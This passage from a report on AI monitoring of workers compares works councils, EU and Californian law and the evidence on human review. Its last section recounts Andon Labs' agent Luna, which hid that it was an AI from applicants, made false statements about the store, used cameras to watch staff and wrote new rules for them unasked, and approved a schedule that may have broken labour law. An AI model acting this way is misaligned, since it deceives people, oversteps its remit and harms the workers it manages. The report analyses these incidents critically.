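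Kuldova (2025), in *Algorithmic Governance, Power, and Social Dialogue in White-Collar Work in Norway*, is far more pessimistic about the Nordic countries. Drawing on several research projects, Kuldova describes unequal battles between union representatives and employers, under the heading "negotiating the impossible". The Norwegian telecoms union that succeeded had a clear legal violation to report, but many union representatives have none and must argue about software they cannot examine.

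### Councils that cannot see inside the system

In the German studies too, the most common weakness of works councils is a lack of knowledge. Haipeter and colleagues reviewed research on works councils and digital technology and found that most councils react to the employer's plans and try to limit the harm, but seldom help to design the system. Representatives in smaller firms often lack time, staff and technical skill. An IG Metall survey found that only a minority of councils heard about projects and took part in them early. Councils also often cannot check whether a system can collect personal data until the employer has bought it, when refusing has become expensive for everybody.

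Councils that only react can still limit monitoring. Councils in logistics and manufacturing negotiated restrictions on performance data from wearable devices and digital assistance systems, and accepted the employer's efficiency gains in return. A council does not need to understand a speech model to insist that nobody uses its scores in a dismissal, but it needs much more knowledge to check whether managers comply.

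Agreements seem most likely to fail at giving workers a continuing part in running the system. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) examines a German logistics company that introduced software to direct storage, picking and inspection. The works council obtained agreements that kept management from using the software to cut jobs or raise performance targets. But workers had no continuing part in running it, which the paper attributes to management knowing much more about the system.

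The Culinary Union in Las Vegas used data from an app that an employer had introduced to find contract violations that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The contract limited the number of rooms a hotel housekeeper had to clean, and the app told housekeepers which room to clean next. The union asked for the app's data during bargaining, and a member's son wrote a program to search it. Within a couple of months, the union had found hundreds of cases, each with a date and time, in which a housekeeper had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. The union then negotiated rules that gave housekeepers back some control over their work and made violations easier to detect.

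Recent surveys suggest that German practice varies widely. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, reports on surveys of managers and works councils in 2024 and 2025. Three-quarters of the managers and two-thirds of the councils saw productivity gains from AI, and both groups reported that staff had become more accepting of it. In both years, however, some workplaces introduced AI cooperatively and others with much conflict. AI use has also spread. In February 2025, works councils told IG Metall that 27% of their establishments used AI, according to Gerst (2026). *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from the German union federation DGB, says that employers often introduce AI in problematic ways and concedes that reliable studies of its effects are scarce. These figures cover all kinds of AI, most of which do not monitor anyone.

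There is less evidence of delay than employers' complaints suggest. Belloc and colleagues found that digital monitoring went with more innovation in working methods. Where workers had representatives, this link was weaker for methods new to the whole market. They suggest that deadlocked talks may have held up some projects. In workplaces where many employees solve unfamiliar problems, monitoring and representation together went with more small improvements. That fits the Chinese phone factory, where workers shared their ideas once managers stopped watching. Works councillors at Telekom and IBM also said that a standard procedure had made councils less likely to oppose an expensive system at a late stage.

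### A study that could settle the question

The comparisons so far have two weaknesses. Workplaces with strong councils also differ from others in size, unions and management, and surveys record whether an employer has monitoring software but not what managers do with it.

Works councils are hard to create for an experiment because employees have to elect them. Researchers could instead offer expert help to a random half of the existing councils that are about to negotiate over AI scoring. IG Metall has already run a similar project, Arbeit 2020, without random assignment. Consultants and union officials held up to ten workshops in each of nearly 100 companies, and about 20 of the companies reached agreements, mostly on procedures.

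Suppose that expert help lowered workers' average stress by 0.1 standard deviations, and that 30 workers in each establishment filled in a questionnaire. Colleagues tend to give similar answers, so 30 of them tell researchers less than 30 strangers would. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level requires, in each of the two groups,

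2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² × (1 + 29 × 0.05) ≈ 3,840 workers,

or about 130 establishments. That is feasible for a union the size of IG Metall. Randomly encouraging workers to elect a council would test the institution more directly, but if the campaign produced a council in only one extra workplace in twenty, and a council had the same effect on stress, the average effect would shrink to 0.005 and the study would need 400 times as many establishments.

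Studies should use the software's own records as well as questionnaires. The records would show which functions the employer had switched on, how often managers opened a named worker's scores, and whether low scores preceded warnings or dismissals. Researchers could compare a veto with weaker rights by collecting these records from a multinational that runs the same scoring system in Germany, Austria and Britain. Employers control the records and have little reason to share them, so a works council would probably have to write researchers' access into the agreement before the system starts.

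## Limits that apply without a works council

Most private-sector employees in Germany, and nearly all employees in Britain and the United States, have no works council that could veto monitoring. They depend on rules that apply to all employers or to certain kinds of employer.

| Rule | What it does | Applies from | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts important decisions that software makes alone | May 2018 | Data protection authorities, with fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover; workers can also sue |
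| EU AI Act, emotion ban | Forbids AI that infers workers' emotions | February 2025 | National authorities, with fines up to €35 million or 7% |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Requires employers to inform workers and provide human oversight | 2 December 2027 | National authorities, with fines up to €15 million or 3% |
| Platform Work Directive | Bans some uses of data and requires a person to decide on closing accounts | National laws, due by 2 December 2026 | National authorities |
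| California AB 1331 | Bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms | 1 January 2027 | State or local officials; up to $500 per violation |
| California AB 1883 | Bans AI tools that infer emotions or collect neural data | 1 January 2027 | State or local officials; up to $500 per violation |
| California SB 947 | Bans discipline and dismissal by software alone | 1 July 2027 | State or local officials; $500 per violation |

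The European percentages refer to a company's worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the higher of the two figures is the limit.

### Emotions and high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, forbids employers to use AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, so the ban does not cover a camera that detects a lorry driver falling asleep, even without the safety exception. The Act also defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. The European Commission therefore concluded in its February 2025 guidelines that the ban does not cover software that infers mood from written words alone.

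A call centre therefore breaks the law if it uses a model to rate the anger in a handler's voice from a recording, but probably doesn't if the model rates the handler's wording as hostile from a transcript of the same call. The Commission's guidelines also allow a call centre to track customers' emotions by voice. An employer could then mark down the handlers whose customers sound angriest, which would punish whoever takes the most complaints.

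The Act treats most other AI monitoring as high-risk rather than forbidden. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that help decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate how they work. A system that scores every call under the worker's name falls within this description. The vendor will have to manage the system's risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer will have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and choose people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. The Act does not give workers a right to refuse the monitoring.

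These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Garrigues confirms that the postponement covers employment systems.

Systems that are already in use by then will escape the duties unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model of a system, so a vendor that sells its first copy of a call-scoring product in November 2027 can keep selling it to new customers without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Makers of such products often replace the underlying language model, so how much the exemption helps them will depend on whether regulators see a new language model as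 a significant change. Public authorities must bring the systems they use into line by August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

The Omnibus did not change the ban on inferring emotions. Its only changes to the list of forbidden practices are new bans on sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Another provision could help workers whose accent the software misinterprets. To find out whether a system underrates an ethnic group, an employer has to know who belongs to that group, and data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The provision now lets employers process it if they strictly need it to detect or correct bias and no other data would do, but they must delete it afterwards. It does not require anyone to look for bias.

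### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Dismissal clearly qualifies, and losing a large part of a bonus probably does. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the worker have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision.

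In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for employers to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a manager sign whatever the software proposes. A German who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA replied that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither would owe the applicant an explanation, because the bank does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score and SCHUFA does not decide on loans.

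Suppose a vendor scores an insurer's calls, and a manager glances at the list and dismisses the five handlers with the lowest averages. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the scoring itself counts as the decision. If the manager also listened to the calls, spoke to the handlers and kept two of them on, Article 22 probably would not apply. The ruling concerned two separate companies, but its reasoning also fits an employer that does its own scoring. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on how much the score influenced the dismissal, even if a person signed it. A dismissed handler will find that influence hard to prove without seeing how often the manager departed from the list.

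A second ruling, from February 2025, helps with this. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that handing over a formula would not be enough. If the company pleads trade secrets, a court or data protection authority has to weigh them against the customer's right. In the EU, a call handler whose bonus depended solely on an AI score could use this ruling to find out which criteria they had failed. British call centre workers often could not find this out, and British courts do not have to follow the ruling.

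### Platform workers

The EU's strictest rules on algorithmic management protect people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 forbids platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, and from collecting any data while workers are not working or offering to work. Platforms also may not use data to predict whether someone will join a union, or to infer workers' health, ethnic origin or migration status. The ban on data about emotions also applies to text, so it covers the transcripts that the AI Act does not.

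Software may propose penalties, but a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can demand a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation. Platforms must also employ enough people with the authority to overrule the software, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions together with workers' representatives. These rules also cover systems that only support a decision, so a platform can't avoid them by having a person make the final decision.

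The directive also gives workers' representatives the right to be informed and consulted and to have the help of an expert, whom the platform pays for if it has more than 250 workers in the country. These rights are weaker than codetermination. But the directive's rules on data and human decisions apply even where workers have no representatives, which matters to couriers in cities where the Federal Labour Court has ruled out a separate works council.

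Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A directive binds states, not companies, so couriers in a country that is late cannot enforce it directly against a platform. National courts should still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The directive does not protect warehouse staff whose employer uses the same kind of software, but the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act could extend similar rules to them.

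### Two answers on Amazon's scanners

Where no specific ban applies, European data protection law requires monitoring to be necessary and proportionate. Two authorities disagreed on whether monitoring through the handheld scanners in Amazon's warehouses met this test.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company 32 million euros in December 2023. It objected to three measurements. One recorded when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which Amazon treated as a sign of carelessness. The other two recorded pauses of ten minutes or more and pauses of between one and ten minutes. With intervals that short, a worker might have to account for almost any interruption. Amazon also kept each worker's detailed figures for 31 days. The CNIL accepted that managers need live data to help someone in difficulty or to move staff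 to where work is piling up, but thought they didn't need a month of detail for this. It considered weekly totals enough to plan work and assess staff. Amazon rejected the findings and appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

In February 2023 the administrative court in Hanover had reached nearly the opposite result about Amazon's warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg. The data protection commissioner of Lower Saxony had ordered Amazon to stop continuously collecting up-to-the-minute performance data on each worker. The court overturned the order, finding that Amazon needed the data to manage the flow of goods, identify training needs, give objective feedback and make fair personnel decisions. It weighed the pressure on workers against these needs and considered it acceptable because the monitoring was open and recorded performance rather than private behaviour.

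The authorities disagree partly because they were judging different things. The German commissioner had tried to stop continuous collection altogether, whereas the CNIL left the scanning alone and objected to certain measurements and the storage. A warehouse that used live figures to direct work and then deleted most of them might satisfy both. The Hanover court and the CNIL do conflict on feedback and personnel decisions, where the court accepted detailed individual data and the CNIL thought weekly totals were enough. The Hanover ruling is also hard to reconcile with the Federal Labour Court's 2017 decision against the insurer's permanent statistics, because those statistics had far more safeguards.

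A general standard can cover practices that legislators did not foresee, but employers and workers may not learn what it means until years after the monitoring begins. Amazon's staff waited more than two years after the 2020 Lower Saxony order for a first ruling.

### California's second attempt

California's legislature has chosen specific prohibitions. Its first broad bill, SB 7, passed both houses in 2025. According to HR Dive, it would have required employers to tell workers in advance about automated decision systems, and to tell workers they disciplined or dismissed if the decision came mainly from such a system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces his reasons. Newsom agreed that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that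 would apply even to the most innocuous tools. The bill would also have stopped employers from relying mainly on customer ratings, which Newsom considered a useful way to reward good staff.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, later introduced the narrower SB 947, which dropped the advance notice and the limit on ratings. The Senate passed it 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, as McNerney's office reported in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

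The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the result, and may not use the result if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must then tell the worker in writing, with the decision, that it relied primarily on software and that a person checked the result. The worker can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. These duties don't apply to an employer that gives the software less weight.

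The June draft required the reviewer to carry out an independent investigation. The law as passed lets the reviewer use "data that was collected or used to produce" the software's result, or other evidence such as personnel files and interviews. If a system recommends a warning for a warehouse picker with 14 unexplained gaps between scans, a manager can corroborate it by counting the gaps in the scan log. If the gaps occurred because the conveyor belt had broken down, the log would not show it. The reviewer would learn this only by asking the picker or the maintenance team, which the law does not require.

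Legislators made other concessions between June and September. The draft covered independent contractors, while the law covers only employees, which leaves out many drivers and couriers. The draft banned employers from basing decisions on predictions of workers' behaviour, but the law bans this only for predictions about workers using their legal rights. Workers now get a description instead of a copy of their data for the past 12 months. A collective agreement can waive the law altogether if it says so clearly and protects workers from algorithmic management in another way.

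According to the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the bill covered low-risk tools, would burden even the smallest employers and would discourage software that can reduce bias. The unions cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that helps people write CVs, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about staff, and 20% of those (12% of all the managers) let it decide without human input. A company's survey of this kind is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, a ban on purely automated decisions would affect what some managers already do.

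The $500 fine is small. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time and costs $120, the fine deters an employer from skipping it only if the chance of getting caught is above 120/500, or 24%. Courts can strengthen the deterrent by adding punitive damages and legal fees, and *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the employment law firm CDF Labor Law, lists reinstatement among the remedies. But workers cannot sue under the law themselves and have to persuade the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to act. The law does make enforcement easier by shifting the burden of proof. Once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules.

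The second law, AB 1883, forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict an employee's emotional state or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the emotion ban as one on the use of biometric data. The statute, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) prints in full, does not limit the ban to biometric data, so it should also cover a model that infers a handler's mood from a transcript, which the AI Act permits. The law's weak point is its exception for tools that "ensure safety", which has no further conditions, so an employer could argue that it tracks frustration to prevent violence at work.

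About 50 employers' organisations fought AB 1331 in 2025. The bill stalled that year, but legislators revived it in a much smaller form, without the ban on monitoring staff while they are off duty. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), employers may not use surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, and employees may generally leave such devices outside. Employers may require a badge for identification or safety if it does not record sound or video and contains no AI. They may also check when somebody enters and leaves, which lets them measure how long each visit takes.

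The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored all three laws, called them the strongest AI safeguards in the country. That may be true, since few other states have any. None of the three laws limits how closely an employer may score ordinary work. For example, a Californian call centre may transcribe every call, rank its handlers by name and pay them by their scores, as long as it follows other laws, including the state's rules against discrimination by automated systems, in force since October 2025.

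### Britain's open question

In 2026 the British government consulted on whether its existing rules on workplace monitoring are adequate. The consultation, which closed on 30 September, covered biometric checks, keystroke logging, productivity scores, automated decisions and algorithmic management. TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees* reported in August that the options were informal guidance, a formal code of practice and legislation. In TechRadar's view, guidance would burden employers least, but a law was quite possible, particularly for AI.

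The government's earlier pledge to make employers negotiate over surveillance technology goes further than guidance. As quoted by the TUC, the pledge also covers workplaces without a union, where elected staff representatives would negotiate instead. The duty would not override existing agreements.

Britain relaxed its rule on automated decisions when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Employers may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the worker and let the worker comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. British workers therefore depend more than before on a review that they have to request after a decision has harmed them.

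### Whether human review works

SB 947, the Platform Work Directive and Article 22 all depend on a person who can correct the software. The best-known court case about such a review involved drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. Uber told the Dutch courts that its specialists had examined each case. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this and found no automated decision. The appeal court disagreed in April 2023 because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or how qualified they were, and nobody had heard the drivers before the decision. It found the human involvement little more than "purely symbolic", so Article 22 applied. Uber then gave two of the drivers too little information about how it had reached its decisions, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties.

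The judgment sets a standard for employers, but the drivers needed years of litigation and a union's support to get it. The judgment also concerned the reviewers at just one company. Psychologists and economists have studied more broadly whether people notice when software is wrong.

In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer missed an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the computer gave wrong advice, about two-thirds of its users followed it, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Officials handling real cases have behaved similarly. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined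 the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Panoptykon, a Polish civil rights group that investigated the system, attributed this to lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the software was objective.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found more independence among staff on a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. For a time, a fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even in cases where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they had evidence that did not come from the score. This finding supports the independent investigation that California dropped.

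Managers who overrule software sometimes make worse decisions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who often hired against its recommendation ended up with staff who left sooner, which suggests that they were mostly following mistaken preferences. A dismissal for misconduct differs from a hiring forecast because it depends on past events that a manager can check. Still, employers have some reason to fear that reviewers with complete freedom will bring back the favouritism that scoring was meant to remove.

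How often reviewers overrule the software is therefore a poor measure of how well they review. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 warnings, 50 of them unjustified. A reviewer who studies each case and one who overrules cases at random could both overrule 50.

| Reviewer | Unjustified warnings stopped | Justified warnings stopped | Total overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies each case | 40 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 59 |
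| Overrules at random | 3 of 50 | 56 of 950 | 59 |

Both overrule 5.9% of the warnings, but the first spares 40 workers an unjust warning and the second only three. A regulator who saw only the totals could not tell them apart. A very low overrule rate, as in Poland, is suspicious only if the software makes more mistakes than the reviewers correct.

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. Green also argues that such rules can do harm by making a flawed system look safe and shifting the blame for its errors to the reviewer. On this view, an employer should first have to show that the software is good enough for the decision and that its staff can oversee it. Defenders of human review can answer that the Pennsylvania staff did catch errors, so the conditions of the review matter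 more than the principle.

Incentives are one of those conditions. A manager who wrongly overrules the software has to answer for it personally, while one who approves a wrong result can point to the system. The Platform Work Directive's protection for reviewers reduces this imbalance by barring platforms from punishing them for disagreeing, but it doesn't give them more time. A reviewer with five minutes per case can read a summary but can't call a courier to hear what happened.

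An employer can test its reviewers by mixing in cases it knows the software got wrong and counting how many they catch. If they catch two out of 20, the review gives workers almost no protection, regardless of the written procedure. The evaluation that platforms must carry out every two years would be a good place for this test, and works councils or regulators could ask other employers for the same figures.

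## AI agents that have supervised people

Laws on human review assume that a manager reviews what the software decides about a worker. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that lets AI systems run real businesses to see what goes wrong, tried to operate largely without such a manager. It put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a shop and its staff. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act through tools such as email. In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee, and Andon Labs dismissed the person. The company knows of no earlier case of an AI boss firing someone.

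Andon Labs had tried smaller versions before. Co-founder Lukas Petersson has described an agent with a phone and a camera that hired somebody to assemble a gym. The company and Anthropic had also put an agent in charge of a lunchroom shop, where staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

### Setting up and hiring

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in the Cow Hollow district and instructed the agent Luna to run a profitable business there. Luna could go online and had a company card and a budget of $100,000. Luna also used email, a phone line and security cameras to run the shop, Andon Market. It chose the stock, mostly books, candles, games and branded goods, and set the prices and opening hours. Customers talk to it by picking up a corded telephone.

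Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, reports that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Luna turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. A language model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and the dismissal gives some reason to doubt this one.

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity. By August it had hired three people, according to Pirate Wires. Their legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wrote at the launch, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added "For now".

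Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that disclosing this in a job advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The best evidence suggests otherwise, at least for interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later.

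Human recruiters made every hiring decision in that experiment, and the successful applicants then worked for human managers. People who don't mind an AI interviewer may still mind an AI boss. If Luna was right that many would, Brehm's theory of reactance gives employers a reason to tell applicants about the AI boss before they accept the job.

SUCCESS, an American business magazine, reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. With so few employees, a difference in experience or Luna's way of negotiating could explain the gap. LobsterBlog, a newsletter that discusses Andon Labs' findings, reports that the company's AI managers paid above the market rate and went higher when asked. A manager that agrees to every request for more money will pay less to employees who don't ask, even if it has no preference for men or women.

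### What Luna did with the cameras

Luna also used the shop's security cameras to watch its staff. According to SUCCESS, it saw an employee checking their phone during a slow hour and updated the employee handbook. Most human managers would have ignored this or spoken to the employee privately, but writing a rule for all staff takes an AI agent almost no effort. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the surveillance alongside false statements by Luna about the store and an attempt to hire somebody in Afghanistan. According to The Next Web, Luna needed a painter for the shopfront and got stuck near the top of an alphabetical menu of countries.

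Luna was much less strict about time. Andon Labs studied four months of management by Luna and by Mona, the agent that runs its café in Stockholm. The two agents approved all 26 requests for time off and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. Seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed, according to LobsterBlog. Agreeing to everything is not always good for workers. Luna approved a schedule with seven working days in a week, which may have broken Californian labour law, according to the Japanese site TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder.

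Staff also depended on Luna being available. When two psychiatry researchers from Boston visited in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not sell them anything because nobody had authorised the staff to take cash or cards. The researchers spent about two weeks arranging to buy mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

### The dismissal

Luna had written the attendance rule itself, six days before hiring. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, once by 68 minutes when they were due to open the shop alone. At that rate, the employee would have been due a warning by about the fourth shift. TechFeed reported that the employee also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

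For weeks Luna did not apply the rule. The handbook had "disappeared" from its memory, in Andon Labs' words. A language model works only with the text it is given at the time. An agent that runs for months has to store older material and look it up, and it has no reason to look up a rule unless something reminds it that the rule exists. The following account of how much prompting Luna needed is pieced together from several reports.

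| What Andon Labs did | What Luna did |
|---|---|
| Left the lateness to Luna | Formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass |
| Told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the employee was the right fit | Found the rule and proposed a warning |
| Pointed out that formal talks, including written warnings, had already taken place | Went through the whole history and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative |
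| Reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee | Began to look for a replacement |

TechFeed reports that Luna first proposed a verbal caution, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that it recommended a formal warning. More importantly, The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe months of escalating warnings and extra training from Luna, but Andon Labs' study of the same four months found no warning for any late arrival. The written warnings that the human manager mentioned might have been about other conduct, or might have come from a person. If so, Luna's own rule about lateness was never fully applied, because the employee was dismissed without a warning for lateness.

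In terms of the inspection model, Luna noticed the lateness often enough, but the employee faced no penalty for it, so the cameras and records deterred nobody. Petersson thinks a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner. That is plausible, though a human boss might also have raised the lateness in the first week, and the employee might then have started arriving on time.

Critics dispute that the AI made the decision. LobsterBlog argues that the manager had made clear which outcome the company wanted, and that Luna complied. The prompt quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), which asked Luna to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", is a leading question. A person may have made the decision and had the software approve it, which is the reverse of the usual worry about human review, that a busy manager will approve whatever the software decides.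 Andon Labs partly concedes this, calling the dismissal a single event in which "we had to remind her to act".

### The same case with other models

Andon Labs then gave the same case to seven AI models, three times each. Four of them recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Andon Labs also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, after somebody on the social network X predicted that it would not fire anyone. GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20% of its runs.

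Three runs are few, since a model that recommends dismissal only half the time has a one-in-eight chance of doing so in all three. A larger problem is that the replays all concern an employee with a poor record. Petersson warned in The Star's report that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". Stronger models may recommend dismissal because they are harsher, or because they read the record better. Giving them the same hints about an employee who had been late twice would help to tell these apart, since only a harsh or compliant model would still recommend dismissal.

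The search for a replacement better illustrates how easily a prompt moves these models. The applicant's record contained several warning signs, including many job changes. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring and read the job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed employee's conduct, 18 of the 21 runs switched to checking references first. Luna then failed to reach any referees, gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. The models also recommended hiring in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant did not get the job because Andon Labs finally required at least one reference before anyone could start.

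Jabarian and Henkel's AI interviewers did well at collecting information that people then used to make decisions. Luna's hiring suggests that saying no is harder for an agent than asking questions. An AI supervisor that accepts almost any applicant and overlooks lateness until somebody objects will probably dismiss more workers than one that checks references at the start.

Reports differ on which model ran the shop when the employee lost the job. The Star and TechFeed name Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 is more likely for August, because two reports name it. Luna could have run on Sonnet earlier, since Andon Labs changes the model. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the tablet in the shop listed Luna's model as "Claude Fable 5.2". The staff therefore had a different model as their manager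 than in August, still under the name Luna, and the replays show that models can judge the same employee differently. German works councils ask for a say over updates for the same reason.

### How far to trust the accounts

Almost everything known about Luna comes from Andon Labs, which chose what to publish and gains from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the company. On its Y Combinator page, *Andon Labs*, the start-up says that it builds organisations without humans in the loop and calls the safety that humans provide "a mirage". It has an interest in showing that an AI can manage people. But it also reported the forgotten handbook, the prompts and the failed hiring, none of which helps that claim, so the facts are probably more reliable than the headlines about them.

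Reporters have independently confirmed some of this account. A part-time employee who had worked there from the start told Pirate Wires that the dismissal had happened. KQED's producer visited the shop for a podcast released on 2 December and interviewed the remaining staff about the effects of the dismissal. But the staff were talking about a company that still pays them, and the dismissed employee has not been named.

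Andon Market also differs from an ordinary employer. It has only a few workers, its owner expected it to lose money, and researchers watch the AI manager. An employer with 400 shops would not have someone reading each agent's logs, so a tardy employee might keep the job for much longer, or lose it because an agent misread the schedule and nobody checked.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, oversees nearly everything else. Mona posted the job advertisements, screened CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers. AP (2026) reported that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left.

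Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's account of the first week. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilos of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf visible to customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

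The shelf shows how little authority Mona had over people who knew the work better, since few baristas would display a human manager's mistakes to customers. The staff could laugh at Mona partly because their jobs and pay depended on Andon Labs rather than Mona, so the café is weak evidence of how people would treat an AI that controlled their wages.

According to Petersson's account in Fortune, the café drew the attention of the Swedish labour authorities and passed their inspection. This is reassuring about conditions in that one café, where a company backed the agent as the legal employer. The inspection does not show whether the agent would have followed the rules without help, and the seven-day schedule in San Francisco suggests that it might not have.

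### When people think software is watching them

Experiments can separate the effect of an AI supervisor from the peculiarities of a single shop by giving everyone the same supervision and changing only whether it appears to come from an AI or a human. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four such studies with nearly 1,200 people.

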